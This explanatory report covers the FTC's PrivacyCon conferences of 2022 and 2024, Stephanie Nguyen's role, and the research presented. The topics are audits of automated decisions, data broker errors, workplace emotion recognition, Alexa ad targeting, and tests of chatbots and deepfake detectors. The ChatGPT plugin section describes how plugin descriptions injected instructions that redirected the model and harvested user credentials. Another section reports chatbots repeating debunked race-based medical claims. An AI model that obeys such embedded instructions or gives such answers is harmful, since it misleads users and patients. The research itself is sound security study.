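# Stephanie T. Nguyen and AI research at the FTC's PrivacyCon conferences

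## What is PrivacyCon, and what part did Stephanie Nguyen play in it?

PrivacyCon is a one-day conference at which outside researchers present work on privacy and data security to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Anyone can watch it online for free. Stephanie T. Nguyen was the FTC's chief technologist, its senior technical adviser, during the seventh conference, in November 2022, and the eighth, in March 2024. She gave opening remarks in 2022 and had no listed role in 2024. Both conferences covered AI, which in 2022 mainly meant software that makes or guides decisions about people. The 2024 programme also covered large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, and deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings that AI has made or altered to seem real.

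### What the FTC can act against

The FTC's privacy lawyers can draw on several statutes, but the broadest is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test is specific to a technology, so a phone app that shares health data without its users' knowledge can violate Section 5, and so can a false claim about what an AI product does.

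When the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can bring a case before an administrative judge or in federal court. A company can settle without admitting liability, but it then owes a civil penalty for each later violation of the order it agreed to. The FTC can also write rules against practices it has reason to think are prevalent, and Section 6(b) of the Act lets it compel companies to answer written questions, even for studies with no enforcement purpose. Research is useful for this work because it can measure how common a practice is and whether people could have avoided an injury.

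### How the FTC chooses the research

Each PrivacyCon begins with a public call for research. The FTC opened the call for 2024 on 27 September 2023, with submissions due on 6 December, according to *Federal Trade Commission Opens Applications for PrivacyCon 2024 Presentations* (2023), a client notice from the law firm Akin Gump. The FTC wanted empirical work: demonstrations, economic analyses, social science, and law or policy articles with an empirical or applied side. Researchers had to present their own work, completed after 1 January 2023, though it could already have appeared at another conference. Staff would reject substantially promotional or commercial submissions. They would accept a submission about a newly discovered security flaw in a particular product only if the researcher had first told the company and given it time to fix the flaw.

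Researchers submitted a title, an abstract of at most one page, a finished paper, draft or extended abstract, and a statement of who had funded the work. On the 2024 form, the FTC also asked whether they had used generative AI tools to produce the work, which it had not asked in its 2022 call.

FTC staff then chose among the submissions at their "sole discretion", weighing quality, relevance to the FTC's work, and the need for a range of topics and viewpoints. The same criteria applied in 2022, when submissions were due by 29 July and the research had to date from after 1 January 2021.

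A place on a panel shows that staff thought a study good and useful to the agency, not that the FTC endorses its findings. Because staff selected papers partly for relevance, the programmes are not a fair sample of research on privacy, let alone on AI. The law firm Wiley, in a summary of the 2022 conference on JD Supra (2022), pointed out that the panels overlapped with a rulemaking the FTC had recently begun on "commercial surveillance", the agency's term under its chair, Lina Khan, for collecting, analysing and profiting from information about people. As part of that rulemaking, the FTC had asked the public about AI, children's privacy and targeted advertising, all of which came up at the conference.

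At each PrivacyCon, researchers give short talks in panels moderated by FTC staff, followed by discussion and questions. The 2024 event had seven panels and twenty speakers. The panel on AI and machine learning had 55 minutes for three studies, including discussion, so nobody could present a paper in much detail. The FTC does not pay the speakers.

The FTC's questions about AI changed between its 2022 and 2024 calls for research. In 2022 it asked mostly about auditing, including whether existing methods detect bias adequately, which measures of fairness are reliable, and what to do about data that companies over-collect or keep too long. Staff also asked how automated decisions affect people who face more than one kind of disadvantage. In 2024 the FTC described a rapid spread of automated tools, including generative AI, over the previous year. It asked about risks both to people whose information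 is used to train a system and to people who use one, and about which kinds of data scraping (the automated copying of material from websites) are most dangerous. It also made deepfakes and voice clones a separate topic. In both years it invited research on "algorithmic deletion", a remedy that makes a company destroy a model or algorithm.

PrivacyCon has not been held every year, although the FTC calls it annual. The FTC scheduled the sixth for 27 July 2021. The seventh followed on 1 November 2022 (FTC, 2022) and the eighth on 6 March 2024, according to that year's FTC programme. There was therefore no PrivacyCon in 2023, and a call for papers from that autumn was for the 2024 conference. In 2026 the FTC's events page still described PrivacyCon as annual, but did not include one among the events it listed for February to May.

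### Nguyen's appointment and her 2022 remarks

Nguyen's field is human-computer interaction design and user research, the study of how people use software and where they have trouble with it. She has a degree in digital media from the University of Virginia and one in public policy from Harvard. According to the FTC's biography of her, she worked on student loan repayment, access to health care and the reunification of migrant children at the US Digital Service, a White House unit that builds online services for government agencies. As a researcher at the MIT Media Lab and at Consumer Reports, she investigated predatory fees in food delivery apps, discriminatory pricing of car insurance and the privacy harms of mental health apps. She also designed systems to protect the privacy of genetic data for a genome project with a million participants. Much of this is the kind of work researchers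 present at PrivacyCon.

Nguyen became acting chief technologist in October 2021, and Khan named her to the post on 3 October 2022. Khan said in the FTC announcement the appointment would help the agency keep pace with technology. PrivacyCon took place four weeks later. The programme lists Nguyen as "Chief Technology Officer", which is the same post.

Nguyen and Khan shared the opening remarks. The schedule allowed 25 minutes for a staff lawyer's welcome and both officials together, so Nguyen cannot have spoken for long. According to the law firm Hunton, she raised concerns about data security and consumer privacy, and urged companies to maintain best practices to protect people's data from unreasonable risks. Another law firm, Wiley, wrote on JD Supra that she described the work of technologists across the FTC, including AI and security experts, software engineers and data scientists. One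 of their jobs is to help write the remedies in data security cases, meaning what a company must do once the FTC has taken action against it. The FTC hoped that other companies would treat those remedies as a model.

Neither firm records a developed argument about AI by Nguyen. Wiley mentions AI only as one of the specialties among the FTC's technologists. In the same paragraph, Wiley does discuss orders to delete models, but as a feature of the agency's recent settlements, not as something Nguyen talked about. Both summaries are brief notes for a legal readership, so they could easily have left out a passing comment on AI, though probably not a main theme.

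Nguyen gave examples of such remedies in a February 2023 FTC blog post, *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*. One was to make a company adopt phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password). Another was to make it set and publish a schedule for how long it keeps data "and then stick to it". She cited the FTC's case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service whose security failures had exposed the data of 2.5 million people. The agency had announced that case on 24 October 2022, eight days before PrivacyCon. These remedies suit any company that holds personal data, whether or not it uses AI.

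### The Office of Technology

The occasion for that post was the launch of the FTC's Office of Technology, a staff of technical experts headed by Nguyen. The National Law Review dates the launch to 17 February 2023. The commissioners approved the office by four votes to none, and the FTC (2023) gave it three tasks: to support investigations and enforcement, from analyzing evidence to designing remedies; to advise staff and commissioners on policy and research, including 6(b) studies; and to follow market trends and new technologies, partly through workshops and research conferences.

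Technologists already worked in the FTC's privacy division and elsewhere at the agency. Nguyen argued that it needed a central office because technology now changed too fast, and came up in too many of its cases, for the agency to find experts one case at a time. She compared this to the spread of radio, which had carried advertisements claiming that a heating pad cured rheumatism and a plaster dissolved bunions. In the 1930s the FTC responded by setting up a special board that reviewed radio transcripts in bulk and asked advertisers for samples of their products.

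AI features more in this post than in either summary of her PrivacyCon remarks. Nguyen gave companies' widespread use of AI as one reason for the office, and her examples of enforcement work included checking whether an "AI-powered" product does what its seller claims and whether automated evaluation systems harm teachers' pay and tenure. But she emphasized staffing and investigation, and mentioned PrivacyCon 2022 only in a footnote, as an example of her team's engagement with research.

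### The 2024 conference

Nguyen was still chief technologist in March 2024, when the Office of Technology was a year old, but her name is missing from the programme and from the FTC's biographies of speakers and moderators. Khan opened the day, and two other commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, spoke later in the morning and after lunch. The FTC had announced remarks by only these three officials, and the National Law Review (2024) later named the same three. The programme has closing remarks at 4:40 p.m. with no speaker listed. The biographies include even the moderators but not Nguyen, so the speaker was probably somebody else, though this is an inference.

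Two senior technology advisers on her staff helped moderate panels. Crystal Grant, a geneticist by training who had worked on algorithmic fairness and genetic privacy at the American Civil Liberties Union, was one of two moderators of the health panel, which included a study of large language models and race-based medicine. Madeleine Varner, who had investigated algorithmic harms in car insurance and housing as a data journalist at The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, helped moderate the panel on mobile device security. Lawyers from the FTC's consumer protection divisions moderated the panels on AI and on deepfakes.

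There is no record that Nguyen had a say in which papers were accepted. The call for submissions leaves selection to "FTC staff" without naming anyone. The FTC named Jamie Hine, a lawyer in its Bureau of Consumer Protection, as the lead staffer for the 2024 conference, and Hine also delivered the welcome in both years. The Office of Technology may have advised on submissions, since advising on research was part of its job, but there is no record that it did.

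### After the FTC

Nguyen's time at the agency ended when the administration changed. In February 2025, under the new chair, Andrew Ferguson, Jake Denton took over as chief technology officer. Jody Godoy of Reuters reported that Denton had been a technology policy researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Since then Nguyen has held research posts at several universities. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's profile, *Stephanie Nguyen*, lists her as a former senior fellow. In July 2025 Georgetown Law (2025) announced that she was joining its Institute for Technology Law and Policy as a senior fellow, on a programme for former federal officials. As of June 2026, her most recent post is at Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, which Khan directs with the law professor Lev Menand. The center's profile, also titled *Stephanie Nguyen*, describes her work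 there as investigative research and helping state and local enforcers detect harms to consumers and competition.

AI is more prominent in this later work than in accounts of her remarks at PrivacyCon. Columbia Law School says she studies the rapid spread of surveillance and AI technologies and what that means for prices. This continues two studies she led at the FTC, for which the agency compelled companies to provide information. One examined investments and partnerships in generative AI, and the other examined surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set the price a particular customer pays.

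## What did researchers tell the FTC about automated decisions in 2022?

In the second panel of the 2022 conference, Sarah Myers West, a senior adviser on AI at the FTC, moderated a conversation among three academics about automated decision-making systems. All three thought companies rarely have to answer for systems that fail or discriminate. They disagreed about how to change that, particularly about whether AI should need approval before sale, as medical devices do. Researchers on other panels described what happens when outsiders try to test the systems companies already use.

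### What an audit can show

An algorithm audit tests how a system treats people, or whether it works as its seller claims. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought audits were good for showing that a type of technology has a problem, but not for policing the companies that sell it. According to the FTC's transcript, *PrivacyCon 2022* (2022), he estimated that there were something like a hundred companies releasing flawed systems for every auditor. People still cited ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, because nobody had a programme for repeating such work on other systems and in other places. Academics have little reason to start one, since they cannot keep publishing papers that reuse the same method. Privacy researchers had spent twenty years exposing online tracking, he said, and most companies had carried on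 because each was unlikely to end up in the news.

*PrivacyCon Illustrates the FTC's Focus on AI and Automated Decision Making Systems*, a summary of the panel by the law firm Wiley Rein, attributes a different point to Narayanan, that audits can help to recognize bias but do not identify its root cause. He does not say this in the transcript. The limitation is real, though, and Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University had encountered it while studying data brokers, the companies that collect and sell information about people.

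Brokers do not readily let researchers test their products, so Sapiezynski and his colleagues first examined them through Facebook, which had bought broker data and let advertisers use it for targeting. In *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues found gaps and errors in the data. They could not tell how many came from the brokers and how many from the transfer to Facebook, so they did not know which problems each company needed to fix.

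For their next study, *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (2022), Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński bought data directly from a broker, Experian. They used a self-service product that, for a short time, anyone could buy without talking to a sales representative. They picked 8,000 people from North Carolina's public voter rolls, balanced by race, gender and age, and bought Experian's record of each person's age. They counted an age as correct if it was within a year of the one on the voter roll.

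Experian had the correct age for 64% of white voters and 51% of Hispanic voters, according to Kaplan and colleagues' poster on the study. It had no matching record for 18% of white voters and 27% of Hispanic voters, and the wrong age for the rest. The rates for Black and Asian voters fell in between. People in poorer zip codes were more likely to be missing from the data or to have the wrong age listed, and this effect was strongest among Hispanic voters.

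This design rules out Facebook as the source of the errors, but it only compares Experian's output with the truth, so it can't show why they occur. Experian might have less complete records on some groups, or it might be worse at matching their names and addresses, and those problems would need different fixes.

The study also leaves open how much harm the errors do. Sapiezynski became interested in the subject after reading that clinics using brokers to verify identity had turned away people eligible for a COVID vaccine. Experian told the researchers that it keeps the data for such sensitive services completely separate, so the study could not draw conclusions about those services. The researchers asked to run the same test on the identity data and never heard back. Sapiezynski wanted landlords, employers and clinics to rely less on brokers, rather than have brokers close the gap by collecting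 more data about minorities.

Later work suggests that the problem extends well beyond Experian. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, including the Experian study's three authors, ran five field tests covering 15 brokers. Brokers were more likely to have profiles of better-off people, and more likely to get those profiles right. Race, gender and type of job often mattered too, though this varied by country.

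### Approval before use

Deborah Raji, a doctoral student at Berkeley who had done several audits herself, agreed that companies faced no accountability. But she thought other industries had shown how to make audits work. Her main example was medical devices. Before selling a device, a manufacturer has to test it and show a regulator the results. The regulator also appoints outside audit organizations and gives them access to the product and some enforcement power. Once the device is on sale, people can report incidents to a database, and auditors can investigate them.

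She based this proposal partly on a survey of about 150 people in algorithm auditing, which she had done with the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against bias in AI. Auditors who work for a company, as staff or consultants, have full access and can catch a problem before anyone gets hurt, but the company can ignore their findings and often keeps them private. Outside auditors are independent but have little access, and sometimes they cannot tell what to audit. For example, a rejected housing applicant may suspect that an algorithm was involved but have no way to find out which vendor the landlord used. Mandatory review before sale would let someone other than the company examine how the system works.

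Narayanan also liked the medical device model, and his own research gives a reason for it. He and his colleague Sayash Kapoor had been collecting evidence that published claims about machine learning often do not hold up. Systematic checks of the papers in a field usually found that most failed basic tests of reproducibility. In one case, researchers trained and tested a system to detect COVID in chest X-rays, but all the patients with COVID in their data were adults and all those without it were children, so the system was detecting age. If peer reviewers miss errors like this, a regulator has little reason to trust a figure from a press release.

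Michael Veale, who teaches digital rights and regulation at University College London, worried about what happens to automated systems after their first use. In interviews with people who work with these systems, he found that public agencies often built them in-house and with care. The staff responsible knew what a system could not do and fitted it into their routines accordingly. Then those people left, or the agency moved the system somewhere else, and new users relied on it for things it did badly. Commercial vendors have an extra reason to extend a system beyond its original purpose, because they recover their costs by selling the same tool to many customers whose problems may differ. A check before sale would miss much of this, which is presumably why Raji wanted incident reports and further audits afterwards.

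Veale mainly objected to treating AI as a product. He said the European Commission had done so in its proposed AI Act by reusing a 1970s approach that also covers masks and high-pressure canisters. Under this approach, legislators set general requirements and private standards bodies fill in the details. That works for deciding what a mask should be made of. But under the Act, these bodies would also make decisions about bias, human oversight and acceptable risk, even though industry dominates them and reading a standard costs about $150.

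He also thought a product test would miss how some companies make their money. A vendor might promise a health agency a prediction tool, but say the agency must first clean and link all its data using the vendor's own software. By the time the tool fails, the agency cannot easily leave the vendor.

Raji accepted that it matters who sets the standards. She suggested including more groups in writing them, or giving outside auditors enough access to test systems against their own measures. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about standards bodies, but it does much less for the health agency, whose problem is its dependence on a vendor, however well the tool performs. Veale added that audits could make such dependence worse if a large AI company sold auditing along with its models and nobody else could check them. The session ended before anyone could respond.

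### Software that infers workers' emotions

Narayanan thought some systems deserved more suspicion because there was no reason to believe they could work. In 2018 he had learned of hiring tools whose makers claimed to predict job performance from a 30-second video, using the applicant's body language and facial expressions but not what they said. He called these tools "elaborate random number generators" and wanted companies to have positive evidence before putting one on the market. Nguyen had made a similar point in her opening remarks, when she described helping FTC lawyers identify when hiring software advertised as recognizing emotions is pseudoscience.

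Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan argued that emotion recognition could harm workers even if it worked. She presented two studies, both awaiting publication. In the first, her group analysed all 86 patent applications it had found by 2021 for inferring emotions in the workplace. The applicants proposed to use text, speech, faces, other biometrics, physical activity and computer use. Most of the benefits they claimed were for employers, though some applicants said their technology would improve workers' mental health.

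Andalibi acknowledged that patent applicants have an incentive to claim as much as possible, so the list is weak evidence of what employers collect. But she used it to warn that if regulators restrict only the analysis of faces, companies can turn to many other kinds of data.

The second study was a preliminary survey of about 400 people. Around 32% saw no benefit to themselves in emotion recognition at work. Some of the others saw potential benefits but still expected damage to their privacy, wellbeing or job security, or bias against people who already face it. One participant with several health conditions said that just knowing about the analysis would harm their mental health. Many participants may never have encountered the technology, so their attitudes do not show how often such harm occurs. Measuring that would be difficult. Andalibi tried to buy access to emotion recognition services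 for hiring so that she could run experiments, but gave up because the vendors demanded so much information about her.

More accurate software would not resolve these concerns, and could make some of them worse. FTC staff had raised the possibility that more accurate biometric technology could mean more invasive surveillance in their call for research, which was reproduced by CDIA, a trade association for companies that sell consumer data. The EU's final AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, however accurate they are, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025.

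### Amazon's smart speakers

Umar Iqbal, then at the University of Washington, tested Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, which outsiders had no way to look inside. When someone talks to an Amazon Echo, the device sends the recording to Alexa, which runs on Amazon's servers. Alexa works out what the person wants, and if the request is for a "skill", an app usually made by another company, Alexa passes it on to that company.

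Iqbal's team tested whether Amazon used these conversations for advertising. They gave Echo speakers different interest profiles by installing and using skills from nine categories, such as fashion or health and fitness, and kept one speaker with no skills for comparison. A custom router recorded where the data went. The researchers then logged a web browser into each speaker's Amazon account, visited popular websites, and recorded the ads and how much advertisers bid to show them. They also collected audio ads from the speakers themselves.

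Amazon received most of the data because every request to a skill passes through it. Another 8.3% of the traffic went to advertising and tracking services. The team asked Amazon for its data on the accounts and found that the company had inferred interests for several of them. It listed the fashion account as interested in beauty, personal care and fashion. An ad for a dehumidifier appeared only on the health and fitness account, where the researchers had installed several air quality skills, and it appeared there seven times. Whether an ad matches an interest is somewhat subjective, so the bids are better evidence. Advertisers bid much more to reach the accounts with skills than the one without, and most of these differences were statistically significant.

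Amazon had told the *New York Times* that it did not use voice recordings to target ads. After Iqbal's research, it acknowledged using data from people's interactions with the speakers. Both statements could be true if Amazon uses transcripts rather than recordings, but in a survey by Iqbal's team, about 63% of people took the statement to the newspaper to mean that Amazon used neither recordings nor anything derived from them. Under the FTC's test for deception, even a literally accurate claim can be unlawful if it misleads people. Users could turn off all targeted advertising from Amazon, but they had no separate setting for data from their speakers.

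### The rule the FTC was considering

The FTC had begun its rulemaking on commercial surveillance in August 2022 with an advance notice, a set of questions for the public and the first step towards a binding rule. The notice contained 95 questions, according to *FTC Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance & Data Security*, a guide by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Comments were due by 21 November, three weeks after PrivacyCon.

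In the notice, the FTC asked how common algorithmic error was, how best to measure it, and whether companies put more weight on automated decisions than their reliability justified. It also asked whether companies should have to certify that their systems meet accuracy standards, and whether the FTC or a third party should write those standards. Raji and Veale were arguing about a similar question. The Center for Data Innovation (2022), a think tank, quoted the FTC's concern that companies' reliance on automated systems was creating "new forms and mechanisms for discrimination" in areas such as housing, employment and healthcare.

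The FTC also defined "consumer" to include workers, so Andalibi's research fell within the scope of the notice, as did a study by Dan Calacci of MIT. Calacci had helped workers at the delivery company Shipt investigate a new pay algorithm, and they found that it had cut pay for more than 40% of the workers who took part.

A rule on commercial surveillance would have given the FTC more power over first offences. The agency usually cannot collect a civil penalty the first time a company violates Section 5, but it could have sought up to $46,517 per knowing violation of a rule. Making such a rule is slow because the FTC has to notify Congress, publish a proposed text, show that the practices are prevalent, hold hearings if anyone requests them, and vote again on the final version. The surveillance rule would have been the agency's first entirely new rule of this type in decades, according to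 the Congressional Research Service's *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules*.

The rulemaking stalled. In November 2024, when it was still pending, Bloomberg Law's *FTC Privacy Rules Will Be in Limbo Until Trump Transition* (2024) reported that the rule's future would depend on Republican commissioners who accused the agency of overreach. The FTC still called the rule "potential" in its September 2025 regulatory agenda. In January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the rules under development, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026). A rule on algorithmic error or discrimination therefore looks very unlikely under the current leadership.

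The FTC is still doing some work on personal data. ABC News' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the agency proposed a policy under which companies could face charges for secretly varying prices according to how much they think each customer will pay. The proposal is much narrower than the 2022 notice and focuses on whether companies tell customers what they are doing.

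## What did the AI research presented in 2024 find?

Six of the twenty speakers at the 2024 conference presented work on AI. Two tested large language models. Umar Iqbal, by then at Washington University in St. Louis, studied outside services that people could connect to ChatGPT, and Jesutofunmi Omiye of Stanford checked whether chatbots repeat false medical ideas about race. The other four covered public expectations about privacy, a stress test based on speech, and two problems with detecting deepfakes. The systems they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the results describe an early generation of products.

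### How ChatGPT plugins handled data

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023 to let it do things a language model cannot do alone, such as look up current flights. An outside company wrote each plugin and ran it on its own servers. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) asked what could go wrong when neither OpenAI nor the user knew these companies.

The company supplied a description of its plugin in ordinary language, with a list of the data it wanted. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT loaded the description into the model's context, the text the model works from during a conversation. When the user typed a request, the model used the description to determine whether the plugin would help. If so, it picked out the listed data and sent it to the company's server. For the travel site Kayak's plugin, that might be a route and dates. ChatGPT could also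 add details the user had not typed, such as their country and state. The model then turned the server's results into an answer.

A phone app has to request someone's location through a fixed programming interface, and the phone can block the request. A plugin's description, by contrast, was text for the model to interpret, so its wording could affect where people's data went.

Iqbal and his colleagues sorted the risks by who could harm whom: plugins and users, plugins and the ChatGPT platform, or plugins and other plugins. They started from known attacks on websites, phones and smart home devices, then compared their list with 268 plugins that were in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023. They read each plugin's description and data requests, and tried out the suspicious ones in ChatGPT. These were the most common risks between each pair:

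| Who is involved | Risk | Plugins capable of it |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulating users, for instance with self-serving recommendations | 37 |
| Plugin and user | Harvesting users' data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Taking over a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Plugin and platform | Taking control of a ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capturing all requests on a topic | 14 |
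| Plugin and plugin | Capturing requests meant for another plugin | 12 |

To use ChatSSHPlug, which managed remote servers, people had to hand over a password or private key. PDF Exporter turned conversations into PDFs by sending their contents to its developer, and in the researchers' test those contents included login details. According to its privacy policy, the plugin did not collect, store or share personal information. The developer may not have kept the data, but the researchers found no attempt to filter out personal information.

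The description of Expedia's plugin instructed ChatGPT to "ALWAYS" use it for travel questions. When the researchers enabled it with two other travel plugins, ChatGPT sent their requests to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction to reply in English. Once it was enabled, ChatGPT answered an Urdu request in English, even though the user had not invoked the plugin. The effect was minor, but a hostile developer could have used the same method to change a whole conversation.

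The counts cover what plugins could do, and Iqbal and colleagues did not find that anyone had used them to attack people. Some of the risky behaviour may have come from bugs, and some was necessary. For example, a PDF converter has to receive the text it converts. OpenAI thanked the researchers but decided that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers replied that users were at risk too. At least one plugin company had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, but OpenAI had not fixed it.

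### What replaced plugins

Users could not start new conversations with plugins after 19 March 2024, thirteen days after Iqbal's talk, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. Existing conversations ended on 9 April. OpenAI had already introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that connected to outside companies through "Actions", which had much the same structure as plugins.

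Iqbal's group next collected 119,274 GPTs and the 4,592 Actions in them for *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024), which was presented at a conference in October 2025. The researchers used a language model to classify the data each Action's description requested and then compare it with the developer's privacy policy. A fifth of the Actions collected ten or more items of data, and some collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibited. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed all their data collection, though nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. The researchers read descriptions and did not run most of the software, so they measured what Actions asked for, and some of the classifications may be wrong.

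GPTs asked for consent before contacting an outside service, but users usually did not know why the service was needed or which data it would receive, according to *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025).

OpenAI then moved on to apps, which can display their own interactive screens inside ChatGPT. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) counted 122 of them in December 2025 and 888 by the beginning of May 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI renamed its app directory the Plugin Directory, so "plugin" now refers to a different system, as Timms explains in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (2026). He adds that ChatGPT now asks before it acts, with settings that control how often it asks, and that company administrators can control which tools are available. His company sells a product through the directory, so he has a reason to present it favourably.

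OpenAI also reviews apps before publishing them, but one weakness that Iqbal's team described in 2023 remains. All the plugins in a conversation shared the same context, so the team recommended isolating them from each other. According to *Confused ChatGPT*, apps used in the same conversation still share the user's messages, the model's answers and the data passing to and from each app. Permission settings help less with this, since a user who approves an action may not realize what other information the app can use.

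### What people expected AI to do to privacy

Patrick Gage Kelley of Google presented a study of how people in ten countries expected AI to affect privacy, and why. Its title begins *"There will be less privacy, of course"*.

An earlier survey, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), found that an average of 52% of people across eight countries expected less privacy because of AI, while 23% expected more. In India, only 31% expected less, compared with 50–64% in the other countries. People were more hopeful about health care, which 56% thought AI would improve.

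The eight-country survey predates ChatGPT, so few respondents were likely thinking of today's chatbots. Surveys like this also measure people's expectations, which may be a poor guide to how much privacy they lose. Google funded Kelley's research and has a commercial interest in AI, but the title he and his colleagues chose is unflattering to the industry.

### Race-based medicine in chatbot answers

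For a long time, doctors used some formulas that gave different results for Black and white patients with the same test values. One calculates eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, from the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes partly from muscle. Older versions raised the estimate for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle and therefore more creatinine. This could make a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than they were and delay treatment. Medical bodies have since rejected the adjustment, but language models still learn from older texts that include it.

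*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chatbots would repeat debunked medical claims about race. Four doctors wrote nine questions based on discredited formulas and on false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical trainees. Between May and August 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each question five times, clearing the conversation each time, which gave them 45 answers per model. Two doctors checked each answer for such claims, and a third settled disagreements.

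All four models gave some race-based answers. The researchers didn't mention race when they asked how to calculate eGFR, but both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race in the calculation. Some answers included the false claim about muscle. Questions about lung capacity produced race-based answers only if they mentioned a Black man or woman. In one such answer, GPT-4 put normal lung function 10–15% lower for Black people than for white people of the same age and size. A doctor who accepted that could mistake a Black patient's damaged lungs for healthy ones. The models also made up several equations.

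The models did better on some of the cruder myths. Every model correctly answered that white people do not have larger brains on average, and GPT-4 was right about pain thresholds in all five runs. But some of Claude's answers claimed a biological difference in pain, and all four models described differences in skin thickness that do not exist. Omiye and colleagues suggested that human feedback during training may have corrected the best-known falsehoods but missed more technical ones. They could not check this because the companies did not disclose enough about how they trained the models.

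The models' answers also varied between runs, so a hospital that tried each question once could easily have missed a problem. Five runs are still very few, and the doctors chose questions likely to expose errors. The study therefore shows that these models could give dangerous answers, but not how often they did so in ordinary use or whether doctors would have followed those answers.

Later research has found other kinds of bias. *Assessing the Current Limitations of Large Language Models*, a review of their use in health care education, describes evidence that the detail and supportiveness of answers about HIV from GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, varied with the race that users mentioned. A checklist of false formulas would not catch this, because each answer might be accurate on its own. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how models explain childhood obesity, cites growing evidence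 that leading commercial models reproduce and sometimes amplify demographic bias. One of its examples is Omiye's study, though, so it is not entirely independent support. Neither paper shows that current models still recommend the old kidney formula. Finding out would require asking them the same questions again.

### A stress test based on speech

Cigna, a large health insurer, offered an online tool that it said could measure psychological stress from about a minute of speech. The tool analysed the words and the sound of the voice. Cigna called it "clinical-grade", but Yawer, Liss and Berisha wrote in *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress* (2023) that they knew of no published evidence that it worked.

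They tested its reliability (whether it gives the same person about the same result twice when nothing has changed) and its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

Sixty people at Arizona State University took Cigna's test twice in one session lasting ten minutes or less. They also completed the Perceived Stress Scale, a well-established ten-question questionnaire. The researchers measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means the two sets of scores agree perfectly and values around zero mean they don't agree at all. They expected a clinical-grade test to score about 0.75, but Cigna's scored −0.106.

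The tool's validity was also poor. The correlation between its scores and the questionnaire scores was 0.20, which was not statistically significant. A person's two speech scores together explained only 6.9% of the variation in questionnaire scores. With sixty people, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but a weak one would be of little use to someone who wanted to know how stressed they were.

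All but one of the participants answered a different question the second time, which could explain some of the disagreement. But Cigna let its users choose their questions too, and encouraged them to retake the test regularly. The participants were also fairly young, with an average age of 26. The paper discloses that two of the three researchers owned shares in a speech analysis company.

Yawer and colleagues argue that speech varies too much for any algorithm to measure stress from it accurately, even with more data. Their experiment can't establish that, because it tested only one product. Their findings do fit Arvind Narayanan's complaint at the 2022 conference about hiring tools that work like random number generators. They also bear directly on the FTC's work, because "clinical-grade" is a factual claim that the agency could ask a company to back up.

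### Missed fakes and false alarms

A deepfake detector typically gives each image a score, and its operator chooses the score above which an image counts as fake. Lowering this cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more real images. Researchers compare detectors across all cut-offs using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

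Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved that there is a ceiling on AUROC for any detector that is also robust, meaning that small random changes rarely alter its verdict. The ceiling depends on how far apart real and fake images are in the detector's internal representation of them (W), compared with the size of the changes it has to tolerate (σ). For a detector whose verdict never changed, the formula simplifies to:

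AUROC ≤ ½ + ψ − ψ²/2

If the changes follow a normal distribution, ψ = erf(W / (2√2 σ)). The standard function erf is 0 here when real and fake images are indistinguishable and rises towards 1 as they become more distinct. The ceiling is about 0.95 when W is twice σ and about 0.81 when W equals σ.

As image generators improve, fakes look more like real images and W shrinks. The operator then has to accept more missed fakes, more false alarms, or a detector that small changes can mislead. Saberi and colleagues also trained detectors of varying robustness on a standard collection of face-swap videos, and the more robust detectors had lower AUROC.

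The theorem does not establish how close current detectors are to their limit, and a detector that represents images differently might separate real from fake better. The experiments also used face swaps from older software. Detectors also have trouble with new kinds of fake. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, note that a detector's performance often falls close to chance on a type of manipulation left out of its training data.

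### Unequal errors between groups

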